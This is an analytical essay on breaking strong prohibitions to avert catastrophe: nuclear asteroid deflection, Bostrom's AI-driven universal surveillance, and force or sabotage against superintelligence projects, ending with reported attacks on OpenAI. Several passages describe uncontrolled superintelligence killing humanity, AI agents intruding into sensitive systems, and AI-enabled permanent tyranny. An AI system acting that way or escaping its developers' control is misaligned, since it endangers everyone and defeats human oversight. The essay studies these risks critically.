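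The safest legal route is a decision by the United Nations Security Council. Under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the Council can respond to a "threat to the peace" by authorising or even requiring states to do what other treaties forbid. But any of its five permanent members can veto a decision. They are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows to have nuclear weapons, so the governments best able to carry out the mission would decide whether to permit it. If the Council could not agree, the General Assembly might recommend the mission, which would show broad support but would not lift the treaty bans.

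A mission that only partly succeeds could move the point of impact from one country to another, where different people would die. The lawyers thought that the state that launched the mission would normally have to pay for the damage, even if it had taken every reasonable care. Compensation would not settle whether moving the impact was morally justified. Sending an asteroid towards a desert and away from a city seems justified even if a few people live in the desert, but they would have reason to ask who had made that decision. International law obliges a state to try to protect its own population within its means, but the group found no duty to help other states in any particular way, so a powerful state could lawfully leave a poorer one unprotected.

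### Whether this breaks the nuclear taboo

Tannenwald describes the nuclear taboo as one against using nuclear weapons on an enemy, so blowing up an asteroid does not break it. Governments tested nuclear weapons for decades while the taboo was growing stronger. Universe Today's *Destroying Asteroid 2024 YR4 Is The Best Option* notes that the United States exploded one in space in July 1962, in the Starfish Prime test. Sagan and Ostro opposed developing the technology early, but they still assumed that governments would relax the treaties if they had to save civilization. The asteroid mission is also easier to defend than the use of nuclear devices to wipe out epidemics, as in Zanders's parody, because nobody lives on an asteroid.

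Others worry that accepting one use of nuclear explosives would complicate the taboo and give governments a reason to describe their own nuclear projects as acceptable. India called its first nuclear test, in 1974, a peaceful nuclear explosion. *Planetary Defense* (2018), a law article, devotes a section to asteroids as a pretext and treats the problem as one of competing risks.

An asteroid programme could also give states a reason to keep nuclear arsenals. Sagan and Ostro noticed that the idea appealed to parts of the American defence establishment when budgets were falling after the Cold War. Time's *Look Out* reported a similar charge, that some weapons scientists were using the threat from space as an excuse to revive their jobs. People's motives for proposing a measure don't show whether it would work, and weapons scientists know more than anyone about how these devices behave. But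 they stand to benefit, which is a reason for others to check the claim that only nuclear explosives would work.

In 2005, Congress ordered NASA to study ways of diverting asteroids. *NASA's Flimsy Argument for Nuclear Weapons* later predicted that the need to keep nuclear devices ready would almost disappear after 2020, as other methods improved. This looks half right, since NASA's DART deflection test worked but nuclear devices remain the main option for asteroids that are large or detected late. That is a weak argument for keeping present arsenals, because no asteroid mission would need more than a tiny fraction of them. A small stock under international control might be enough, but if countries had otherwise disarmed, they would have to trust whoever guarded it.

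Testing nuclear devices for use against asteroids may threaten the taboo more than using one in an emergency. *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020) argues that engineers need to test the whole system long before an emergency, because a device must work reliably after perhaps years in space. It also raises the question of whether states should change the law to let the major spacefaring nations run such tests. A single explosion, approved by the Security Council against an asteroid that every observatory can see, would be hard to mistake for permission to use nuclear weapons in war. A series of tests would look much more like an ordinary weapons programme and would resume the explosions in space that governments agreed to end in 1963.

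### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro's main objection was that engineers who can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto such a course. The means of protection might therefore add more risk than it removes, a problem that became known as the deflection dilemma. This objection had little to do with the taboo, since it applies to any method powerful enough to move a large asteroid, nuclear or not.

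They admitted that causing an impact is harder than preventing one, but thought it would take less than ten times the effort. They estimated that of the roughly 100 asteroids then known to be as large as a kilometre across, only about one a century would pass close enough for anyone to divert it into Earth. But they expected the surveys meant to protect Earth to find some 2,000, and then an attacker might need only a few years to find a suitable one and redirect it.

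On Sagan and Ostro's figures, a natural catastrophe happens every 500,000 years, so a perfect defence removes a risk of 1 in 500,000 a year. It does more harm than good if the yearly chance that someone uses it to cause an equally bad impact is higher than that. Sagan and Ostro thought this chance was unknown but probably much higher, and noted that Hitler had ordered the destruction of Germany in 1945. Nobody can demonstrate whether the yearly risk of misuse is above or below 1 in 500,000.

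Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* argues that asteroid weapons are not a near-term concern. A state that could send nuclear devices to an asteroid would already have missiles that arrive in half an hour, whereas the asteroid would take months or years. Other governments might notice the change of course and try to reverse it, and an impact large enough to ruin civilization would ruin the attacker too. These points make asteroids a poor weapon of war, but they apply less to the attacker Sagan and Ostro feared most, who wants to kill as many people as possible and does not expect to survive.

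Sagan and Ostro proposed searching for asteroids before building a defence against them. Six telescopes could find over 95 per cent of the large ones within thirty years for about 300 million dollars, and would probably give decades of warning or more. Humanity would lose almost nothing by waiting until a real threat was found, and later technology might be cheaper and safer. This is good advice about large asteroids, but it conflicts with the case for testing in advance, and it fails for comets that arrive from the outer solar system with only a few months' warning. Sagan and Ostro accepted that gap. They estimated that comets might make up a quarter of the serious hazard, but thought a defence against them was unaffordable and would bring even less acceptable risks.

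### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024, and monitoring centres soon found that it might hit Earth on 22 December 2032. By the end of January the chance of impact had passed 1 per cent. On 29 January the International Asteroid Warning Network issued its first official notification of a potential impact (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026, *Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4*). The asteroid was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but far too small to threaten civilization.

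The estimates then changed quickly, as Sky at Night Magazine records:

| Date in February 2025 | Chance of hitting Earth |
|---|---|
| 7 | 2.3% |
| 17 | 2.6% |
| 18 | 3.1% |
| 19 | 1.5% |
| 20 | 0.28% |
| 23 | 0.005% |

The peak of 3.1 per cent was the highest NASA had recorded for an object of this size or larger. The probability rose because new observations had made the asteroid's predicted position more precise, not because the asteroid had come any closer to hitting. Astronomers start with a wide range of places where an asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact. Each new observation narrows the range, and while Earth is still inside it, Earth takes up a larger share and the probability rises. Once the range excludes Earth, the probability drops sharply.

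On 5 February, when the chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was about 1.9 per cent, SMPAG judged it premature to recommend any mission. *Preliminary Analysis into the Feasibility of Missions to Asteroid 2024 YR4* (2025) found many launch opportunities, including some for a spacecraft that would strike the asteroid, as DART struck Dimorphos.

In late February, once new observations had all but ruled out an impact on Earth, the Moon became the more likely target. NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025) gave a 1.7 per cent chance of a lunar impact, which later rose to 4.3 per cent. Such an impact would not endanger people on the ground, but the debris might threaten satellites and astronauts. In September 2025, Barbee and colleagues, some of whom worked at America's nuclear weapons laboratories, published options for preventing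 it. They considered deflection impractical because the heaviest plausible estimate of the asteroid's mass was about fourteen times the lightest, so a push strong enough for a heavy asteroid might shatter a light one. Breaking it up looked possible, either by hitting it with a spacecraft launched between April 2030 and April 2032 or by using a nuclear device launched between late 2029 and late 2031.

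This study of options did not recommend the nuclear one, but it shows how far an exception can be extended beyond its original purpose. People defend breaking the test ban because an asteroid might end civilization, whereas this detailed nuclear plan, with launch dates, was meant to protect satellites and astronauts. The plan would almost certainly have failed the legal test of necessity, because a collision offered another way to do the job.

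Astronomers did not expect to see the asteroid again until 2028. Barbee and colleagues warned that if governments waited until then to be certain, some missions would no longer be possible. But the James Webb Space Telescope detected it in February 2026, when it was one of the faintest asteroids ever observed. It will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the centre of the Moon, according to calculations in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact* (de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues, 2026). As of September 2026, astronomers have ruled out any impact on the Earth or the Moon for at least a hundred years, according to *Thermophysical characterization of the potentially hazardous near-Earth object 2024 YR4* (Farnocchia, 2026).

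One of Barbee and colleagues' example plans called for a spacecraft carrying a nuclear explosive to launch in December 2030. They thought this plan might let governments wait for the Webb telescope's result before building anything, so the delay would probably have done no harm even if the result had been bad.

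## Universal surveillance against catastrophic technologies

Telescopes can find a dangerous asteroid decades before it arrives, but nobody has a comparable way to find a dangerous invention in advance. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asked what would happen if scientists discovered a way for almost anyone to destroy a city. He thought civilization might then survive only if governments could watch everyone all the time.

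### The urn of inventions

Bostrom compares human creativity to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey balls are moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He thinks luck rather than care has kept humanity from drawing one, and points out that people cannot un-invent things.

Bostrom's main example is an alternative history of nuclear weapons. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. Bostrom supposes instead that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Szilard could not have kept this secret for long. To persuade other physicists to stay silent, he would have had to tell them why, and sooner or later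 someone else would have made the same discovery. Governments could have confiscated batteries and banned glass, but by then extortionists, nihilists and people who just wanted to see what would happen would have destroyed many cities.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More exactly, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features:

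- States cannot monitor people well enough to stop every individual or small group from committing a serious crime.
- The world has no reliable way to make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and governments have very varied motives. Many are self-interested, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves.

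Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output that lasts over a decade. Humanity could recover from some of these disasters, even though 15 per cent is now about 1.2 billion people. Bostrom also defines a version of the hypothesis about existential catastrophe, but he chose a lower threshold because he thought lesser disasters could justify drastic measures too. He regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

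He describes four kinds of vulnerability, each with its own imagined case:

| Bostrom's name for the case | What makes the world vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction |
| Safe first strike | Powerful states have strong incentives to use a devastating weapon, for instance because whoever strikes first survives |
| Worse global warming | Many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up to a catastrophe |
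| Surprising strangelets | An experiment that careful people consider safe destroys the world by accident |

Universal surveillance is mainly an answer to "easy nukes", technologies that would let individuals or small groups cause mass destruction. It is less necessary against pollution, because governments can penalise polluters after the fact, and it would not prevent a first strike by a state, because the state's own police would not stop it. Bostrom even thinks stronger domestic control might make wars worse, since the bloodiest ones depended on states that were good at conscription and propaganda.

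### Four ways out

Bostrom describes four ways a vulnerable world could become safe: restricting technology, changing human motives, policing individuals so effectively that none could carry out an attack, or creating global governance strong enough to control states.

He thinks a general halt to technological development is unrealistic and would itself be an existential catastrophe. He does want to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, but if no good protection is possible, this only delays the danger.

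Changing motives would also achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the number of people who want to destroy civilization would reduce the risk from easy nukes and similar inventions by perhaps 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how destructive such an invention would be, so devastating civilization might take one user, ten or a thousand. He treats each power of ten in the number of users needed as about equally likely. Halving the number of willing users prevents the catastrophe only if the original number was enough to cause it and half that number is not. A factor of two is about 0.3 of a power of ten, so if the possibilities cover six powers of ten, halving prevents the catastrophe in 0.3 ÷ 6, or 5 per cent, of cases. If they cover three, the figure is 10 per cent.

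This leaves policing and global governance, and some dangers would require both. If a single attack could kill billions, Bostrom writes, a state that refused to monitor its citizens because its constitution protects privacy would be a "delinquent member of the international community". Someone would have to be able to compel such a state to conduct surveillance, and on his argument a dominant superpower would be enough.

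### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom calls his imagined system the High-tech Panopticon, after an eighteenth-century prison design in which one guard could see every inmate. Everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, and AI software classifies what the wearer is doing. If something looks suspicious, the software sends the recording to a "freedom officer", who can question the wearer or send police or a drone. People may take off the tag only where other sensors can watch them, including in most buildings and vehicles. The software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until an investigation needs them, and both software and human supervisors monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers how else a government could use the system.

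He did not estimate what this would actually cost. He wrote that if the cost of watching one person fell to about US$140 a year, watching everyone would take less than 1 per cent of world economic output. For eight billion people that is

140 × 8,000,000,000 = $1.12 trillion a year.

He thought the system might still save money by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

Bostrom also mentions that governments without such a system might imprison anyone who, according to unreliable indicators, had a more than 1 per cent chance of trying to destroy a city. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

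Even that ratio would be hard to achieve. If one person in a million would destroy a city given the chance, there would be 8,000 such people worldwide. A test that identified all of them but wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand would also flag eight million innocent people. Only about 0.1 per cent of those flagged would be plotters, so meeting Bostrom's 1 per cent standard would require cutting false alarms to about a tenth of that number.

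### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against universal surveillance. He claims that the more likely the hypothesis is to be true, the more reason people have to favour stronger policing and global governance. He suggests starting with narrower measures, such as tracking dangerous materials, checking the backgrounds of some laboratory workers and strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention. He also wants to maintain the taboo on biological weapons, which Baum was willing to damage. When he presented the idea at a TED conference, he spoke of "massive risks" in mass surveillance and global governance, according to Futurism's *Big Brother*.

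But he also argues that waiting for a clear danger could be fatal. A laboratory might publish a result, and a week later a blogger might explain how anyone could use it to kill on a huge scale. Governments might then have only days or hours to respond, but the Panopticon would take years to build. They could build it in advance and leave most of it switched off, which Bostrom calls "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits is risky. He quotes a warning by Julian Sanchez about compulsory cameras in every home that police may activate only with a warrant. Even if the police obeyed the law for many years, a later government could use the cameras illegally.

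The list of policy implications at the start of the paper is blunter than the discussion. One item is that civilization "would need" worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general defence against easy mass destruction. The claim is conditional, but someone who read only the list could easily mistake it for a recommendation.

### Privacy, innocence and prediction

The Panopticon would breach the prohibition on spying on people without cause. The law, however, lets governments limit the right to privacy, unlike the right to freedom from torture, which allows no exception. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. The European Convention on Human Rights permits interference if it has a basis in law, serves an aim such as national security and is necessary in a democratic society. Judges take necessity to include proportionality,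 so they weigh the intrusion against its benefits and may ask whether a less intrusive measure would work.

The European Court of Human Rights has applied this test to surveillance of large numbers of people. In 2008 it ruled that Britain could not indiscriminately keep the fingerprints and DNA profiles of people suspected but not convicted of crimes. In 2021 it accepted that states may intercept communications in bulk, but found that Britain's safeguards were inadequate, partly because no independent body had to authorise the interception.

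The law does not rule out every form of mass surveillance, and a government facing real easy nukes could argue that extraordinary monitoring was necessary. A government would have much more trouble justifying the Panopticon today, when nobody can identify an invention that makes it necessary. Bostrom's argument about timing conflicts with the legal test, because he thinks governments may have to build the system before they have the evidence a court would want.

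In law, the presumption of innocence mainly protects people charged with a crime, and a person wearing a surveillance tag has not been charged with anything. But *Big Data* (2015) argues that large-scale surveillance calls the principle into question by treating everybody as guilty until proven innocent. Airport security also searches everyone, and few passengers feel accused, but they can leave the airport, whereas nobody could leave a system of universal surveillance.

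Imprisoning people because of a prediction is harder to defend, since it breaks the ban on punishing people for what they have not done. A government could say that the policy, like quarantine, was meant to prevent harm and not to punish. But quarantine usually ends within weeks, and a medical test can often show that a person is no longer infectious. If a computer calculates a 1 per cent chance that someone will destroy a city, that person has no obvious way to show that he won't.

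### How prevention could make tyranny permanent

Police who can stop every attack can probably also stop every revolt. In a chapter of Bostrom and Ćirković's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan had already examined what might make tyranny permanent. Totalitarian governments, which try to control nearly every part of life, have not lasted long so far, and Caplan asked whether this was inevitable or a matter of luck. Nazi Germany fell only because it lost a war. The Soviet Union and Maoist China were very secure while they were starving millions of people, and became milder after Stalin and Mao died because the new leaders were unwilling to keep sacrificing lives and wealth.

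Caplan thought these leaders lost faith partly because they could see that people in freer countries were richer and happier. A totalitarian government can shut out the rest of the world, as North Korea has, but it then falls behind its rivals, which may eventually conquer it. A totalitarian world government would have no rivals, so its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate for centuries without risk of conquest.

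Surveillance itself worried Caplan less. He wrote that better surveillance was "unlikely to make totalitarianism last longer", because governments had kept whole nations in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He thought the real threat to such a government was officials who had privately stopped believing in it, and he expected brain scans or genetic selection to keep them out of power better than cameras would. This weakens the objection to surveillance by a single country, but not the objection to Bostrom's full solution, which includes the strong global governance that Caplan feared. The tags might also do more to protect such a government than Caplan expected cameras to do, because a reformer such as Mikhail Gorbachev needs allies and would struggle to sound them out if every conversation were recorded.

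Permanent tyranny would itself be an existential catastrophe. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) concludes this about a stable regime based on AI surveillance. According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a regime could make its rule permanent only by dominating much of the world and then eliminating outside competition, internal resistance and political change. No totalitarian state has come close, but 80,000 Hours sees some chance that AI, surveillance and autonomous weapons will soon make this possible.

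Suppose that universal surveillance would cut the risk of extinction from 10 to 2 per cent, and that permanent tyranny would be exactly as bad as extinction. The benefit is

10 − 2 = 8 percentage points.

Surveillance then does more harm than good if it adds more than 8 points to the risk of permanent tyranny. The limit rises to 16 points if tyranny is only half as bad as extinction, and falls to 4 if it is twice as bad. Caplan suggested that an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. The calculation also leaves out everyone's loss of privacy, which would be certain even if no tyrant ever took over.

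Caplan guessed that there was a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge in the next thousand years and then last at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if it fell to one. The gap of 24.9 points is about three times the limit in the example. But a government that lasted a thousand years might not be permanent, and someone who put the danger of easy mass destruction above 10 per cent would accept a higher limit. Caplan conceded that if humanity were really doomed without decisive action, a small chance of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. In a post for Econlib (2008), he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that efforts to prevent other catastrophes would end in tyranny.

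The assumed 8-point benefit may also be too generous. Caplan argued that totalitarian governments are bad at foreseeing disasters because people are afraid to report bad news. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade. If the system became tyrannical, it might therefore get worse at preventing catastrophes, although Caplan thought totalitarian governments could deal very effectively with dangers they took seriously.

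### Bostrom's replies and his critics

Bostrom has three main replies to the fear that surveillance would lead to tyranny. Engineers might design the system so that several independent bodies had to agree before anyone could use it, and so that each official saw only what they needed. Building it carefully in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by preventing a worse system from being built in a panic. And even if surveillance did make tyranny more likely, protection against easy mass destruction might be worth the added risk.

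The safeguards would help only as long as nobody with the power to remove them wanted to, and Bostrom leaves open how likely they are to work. He also recognises that other governments might copy even a well-run system without its safeguards, which weakens the hope that it would prevent something worse. His last reply is logically correct, but whether the protection is worth the risk depends on two probabilities that nobody knows.

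Bostrom and Caplan had disagreed about world government years earlier. According to Caplan, Bostrom suggested in correspondence that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than today's divided world does. Caplan answered that any world government would begin democratically, but that if it later became totalitarian, no free country would be left outside it.

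Robin Hanson, another economist, observed in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Bostrom has for years pointed out future problems that more governance could help with. Anyone who searches for such problems will find plenty, so judging whether the world needs more governance also requires searching as hard for the problems it could cause.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković proposes two additions to Bostrom's list of remedies. One is to map which technologies lead to which, so that researchers could identify dangerous ones before anyone develops them. He thinks Bostrom treats invention as too random, since new technologies grow out of existing ones. Mapping would be less intrusive than watching everyone, but a good map would also show a would-be mass murderer which technologies to pursue.

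Ćirković also proposes fighting totalitarianism because he thinks it creates people who want to destroy the world. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, oppressive surveillance could produce some of the attackers it is meant to catch. But a novel is weak evidence for this, and on Bostrom's assumptions the number of attackers has little effect on the risk. If halving the number reduces the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by about as much.

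### What AI has changed

East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff to watch some 16 million people. At that ratio, watching eight billion people would take about 45 million staff. Suppose instead that software watched everyone and raised one false alarm per person per year, and that an officer needed five minutes to deal with each. About 230,000 officers working eight hours a day could handle them all.

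AI has already begun to save labour in this way. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of sustaining mass surveillance, now that software can collect data and identify people automatically. Several American police departments have used software to predict crime, and companies sell surveillance technology internationally. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* cites examples from every major region, in advanced democracies as well as closed autocracies. It also argues that companies' close monitoring of their customers has accustomed people to a level of surveillance they once found unacceptable. The taboo may therefore weaken without any government arguing against it. Bostrom thought societies might drift into near-total surveillance because it was convenient.

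Cheap monitoring does not guarantee reliable prevention, and present technology is closer to providing what a tyrant needs than what Bostrom's plan needs. A government can frighten its opponents with software that makes many mistakes, whereas Bostrom's system would have to catch almost every attacker. Software would have very few real cases from which to learn what preparations for an attack on civilization look like, and someone using a new invention might do nothing that resembles them.

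### Screening DNA orders

Governments can also monitor particular materials without watching everyone. Laboratories often order custom-made DNA from specialist companies, which can compare each order with the genetic sequences of known dangerous organisms and check who the customer is. Many large suppliers have done this voluntarily since 2009. The main weaknesses are that customers can look for a supplier that doesn't check and that some laboratories can make DNA on their own machines. Bostrom suggested having a few closely monitored companies make DNA for everyone, instead of letting people buy their own machines.

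Screening interferes with privacy far less than a tag, because it affects only people who order DNA and reveals little about them beyond their orders. Other measures that Bostrom favours, such as better air filters and earlier detection of outbreaks, don't have to identify anyone and would also help against natural diseases.

These measures make universal surveillance harder to justify even if they are imperfect. If they cut the 10 per cent risk of extinction in the earlier example to 4 per cent, surveillance could cut it by only 2 points more, and would do net harm if it raised the risk of an equally bad tyranny by more than 2 points. Bostrom answers that narrow measures protect only against particular kinds of danger. Screening DNA, for example, would not protect against a weapon that anyone could make from glass, metal and a battery.

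## Force against the development of dangerous AI

Today's most advanced AI is harder to hide than a weapon made from glass, metal and a battery, because developers train it on thousands of specialised chips in data centres that satellites can see. A government that wanted to stop a project could find the building and destroy it. Since 2023, several writers have argued that governments should be ready to do this, or have predicted that they will.

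These writers fear superintelligence, meaning AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. If its developers failed to control it, it might kill everyone, on purpose or as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. Nobody has built such a system, and experts disagree about the danger. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of people at leading AI conferences. Asked about AI that outperforms humans at every task, 38 per cent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, at 10 per cent or more.

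An attack would break different prohibitions depending on who carried it out. States that bombed a data centre to enforce a treaty would have to justify the attack under the United Nations Charter, which bans force between states. A state acting alone would have to do the same, but could not claim that other governments had agreed to the rule it was enforcing. A private person who attacked a laboratory or its staff would be committing arson or murder.

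### Enforcing a treaty

In March 2023 the signatories of an open letter asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), refused to sign because he thought they were asking for too little. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), an article for Time, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs. Governments would first agree on the ban and track the chips. If a country outside the agreement then built a large computing cluster, the participating governments should be willing to destroy it by airstrike. He also wrote that nuclear-armed allies should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely. The airstrike he proposed would be conventional, but it might provoke a nuclear war.

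In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, made the case at greater length in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their plan, governments that learn of a forbidden data centre first ask the country not to build it and then warn that they will destroy it. They use sabotage, cyberattacks or conventional bombing only if the warning fails, but they do so even if the country has nuclear weapons.

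Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, have drafted a detailed agreement. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 needed. Runs above 10²² operations would need approval. Anyone with more than 16 top-end chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. The halt could last decades. If a state or group worked towards superintelligence anyway, the coalition would start with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could then disrupt the work by "other means at their disposal", wording broad enough to cover bombing.

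The target of any such force would shrink over time. Scher and colleagues report that better methods cut the computing needed to reach a given level of ability to about a third each year. After three years, work that once took 16 chips would take

16 ÷ 3³ ≈ 0.6 of a chip.

A government can bomb a data centre but not every home computer, and policing home computers would require something like Bostrom's surveillance. The draft agreement therefore also bans research into more efficient training and lets inspectors interview researchers and monitor where they work. Scher and colleagues admit that such powers could help an authoritarian government, but they think uncontrolled development is more likely to produce such a government.

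*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) points out that even if superintelligence would kill everyone, the book must still show that a treaty is the best way to prevent this and that governments must adopt it now. The book argues for these claims far less fully than for the danger itself. Justifying bombing to enforce the treaty also requires showing that the bombing would do more than delay superintelligence.

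Some figures show how much depends on this. Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed country adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a nuclear war that kills six billion people, as in the larger war that Robock and colleagues modelled. The expected cost is 60 million lives. Counting only the eight billion people now alive, the strike breaks even if it lowers the chance of extinction by

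60,000,000 ÷ 8,000,000,000 = 0.0075, or 0.75 percentage points.

If the project had a 10 per cent chance of ending humanity, the strike would need at least a 7.5 per cent chance of permanently removing that danger. This may be hard to achieve, because the country could rebuild and others could continue their own projects. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped all its AI work, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

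### Sabotage between rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because armed forces want the capabilities it would forbid and neither side could check whether the other was complying. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran the data company Scale AI. They expect rivals to restrain one another, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction by analogy with Cold War mutual assured destruction.

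Hendrycks and colleagues reason that a state close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it can control the system. Losing control would endanger everyone, while keeping it might let the state dominate every other country. Rivals will therefore sabotage the project before it is finished. Data centres are hard to protect, and burying one could take three to five times as long as building it above ground, so a state that expects sabotage has little reason to try for a monopoly. Hendrycks and colleagues think the great powers are already in this position.

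"Superintelligence Strategy" describes an escalation ladder that runs from spying to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres or their power plants, and finally wider hostilities. The paper argues that physical attacks are probably unnecessary. To keep disputes from escalating, it recommends that states make the ladder known in advance, put data centres far from cities, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a building that only runs ordinary services.

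Most of these threats are easier to defend morally than a threat to destroy cities. Finnis, Boyle and Grisez condemned nuclear deterrence because it requires an intention to kill civilians, but a government that plans to disable computers need not intend anyone's death. The exception is threats at the top of the escalation ladder, which might target things that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues are also partly predicting that states will probably sabotage one another, which doesn't show that they should.

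The comparison with nuclear deterrence is weakest on detection. Radar can show a missile launch, but to deter AI development, a rival would need to know how far a secret research project had got. Scher and colleagues think large secret state-run AI facilities probably don't exist yet but may appear as governments recognise what is at stake. They also warn that a major advance in training methods could come with little notice. The threat of sabotage can't stop a project that goes undetected, and a government that wrongly believes a project exists could attack an innocent country.

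Even with perfect intelligence about each other's AI projects, governments would have to agree on what justifies an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues worry most about AI that carries out AI research with no human involvement, because each generation could quickly build a stronger one. But companies automate this work gradually, and Scher and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably predict when a system will develop dangerous capabilities. One government could think its AI work was far from justifying an attack when its rival thought it already did.

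Some covert sabotage leaves few signs, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage because it limits the diplomatic damage. But sabotage will not deter a government that cannot tell it from an ordinary fault, much as a secret biological weapon could not deter anyone in Koblentz's argument. Such a government may also mistake a fault for sabotage and retaliate. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes a similar worry from the researcher Christopher LaRoche. If AI agents accidentally got into sensitive American or Chinese systems, he wrote, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that this was not a deliberate attack.

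### The UN Charter and the bombing of nuclear sites

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another, except when the Security Council authorises it or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but training an AI model is not an armed attack, and the danger may be years away. Lawyers have considered whether necessity could excuse using a nuclear device on an asteroid, but it cannot excuse aggression against another state.

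Countries that join a treaty can agree to inspections and penalties, but they cannot consent on behalf of a country that stays out. To bomb such a country lawfully, they would almost certainly need the Security Council's authorization. A coalition led by the United States and China would start with two of the five permanent members, and would have to persuade Britain, France and Russia not to veto the action. A state acting alone against a great power does not have this option. If the International Court of Justice was right that threatening unlawful force is itself unlawful, then threatening the upper steps of the escalation ladder in *Superintelligence Strategy* is illegal even if no state ever takes them. The law on covert cyberattacks is less settled.

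Governments have attacked nuclear facilities for similar reasons, with mixed results. When Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, the Security Council unanimously condemned the attack, and Iraq then pursued a bomb in secret with more determination. When Israel destroyed a reactor in Syria in 2007, few governments protested and Syria did not rebuild it. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. Seventeen months later, President Trump was still telling Xi Jinping, China's leader, that they shared an interest in keeping Iran from getting a nuclear weapon, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

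The United States also considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, as Hendrycks and colleagues mention. It did not act, and China tested a bomb in 1964. No nuclear war has followed, but, as in the Soviet case, this doesn't show that the risk was small.

A strike on an AI data centre would probably gain less time than a strike on a reactor, because while plenty of chips exist, a government that loses one data centre can move the work to another. If the world had dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, Scher and colleagues estimate that a country might need a decade or more to build the infrastructure for superintelligence.

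### Attacks by individuals

In November 2025 OpenAI told staff to stay inside its San Francisco offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. On 10 April 2026 a man threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's home. Security staff put out the fire. Police arrested a 20-year-old from Texas, who had allegedly gone on to OpenAI's offices and threatened to burn them down. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder, and he also faces federal charges. *Man who vandalized Sam Altman's home claimed AI would end humanity* (Thubron) reports that police found a document on him that warned of human extinction and called for the killing of AI executives.

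The courts have yet to test these allegations. In June police were trying to identify a woman who might have helped him (Maxwell, *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack*, 2026). In July a judge set a date for his preliminary hearing, and new details of his mental health emerged (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026).

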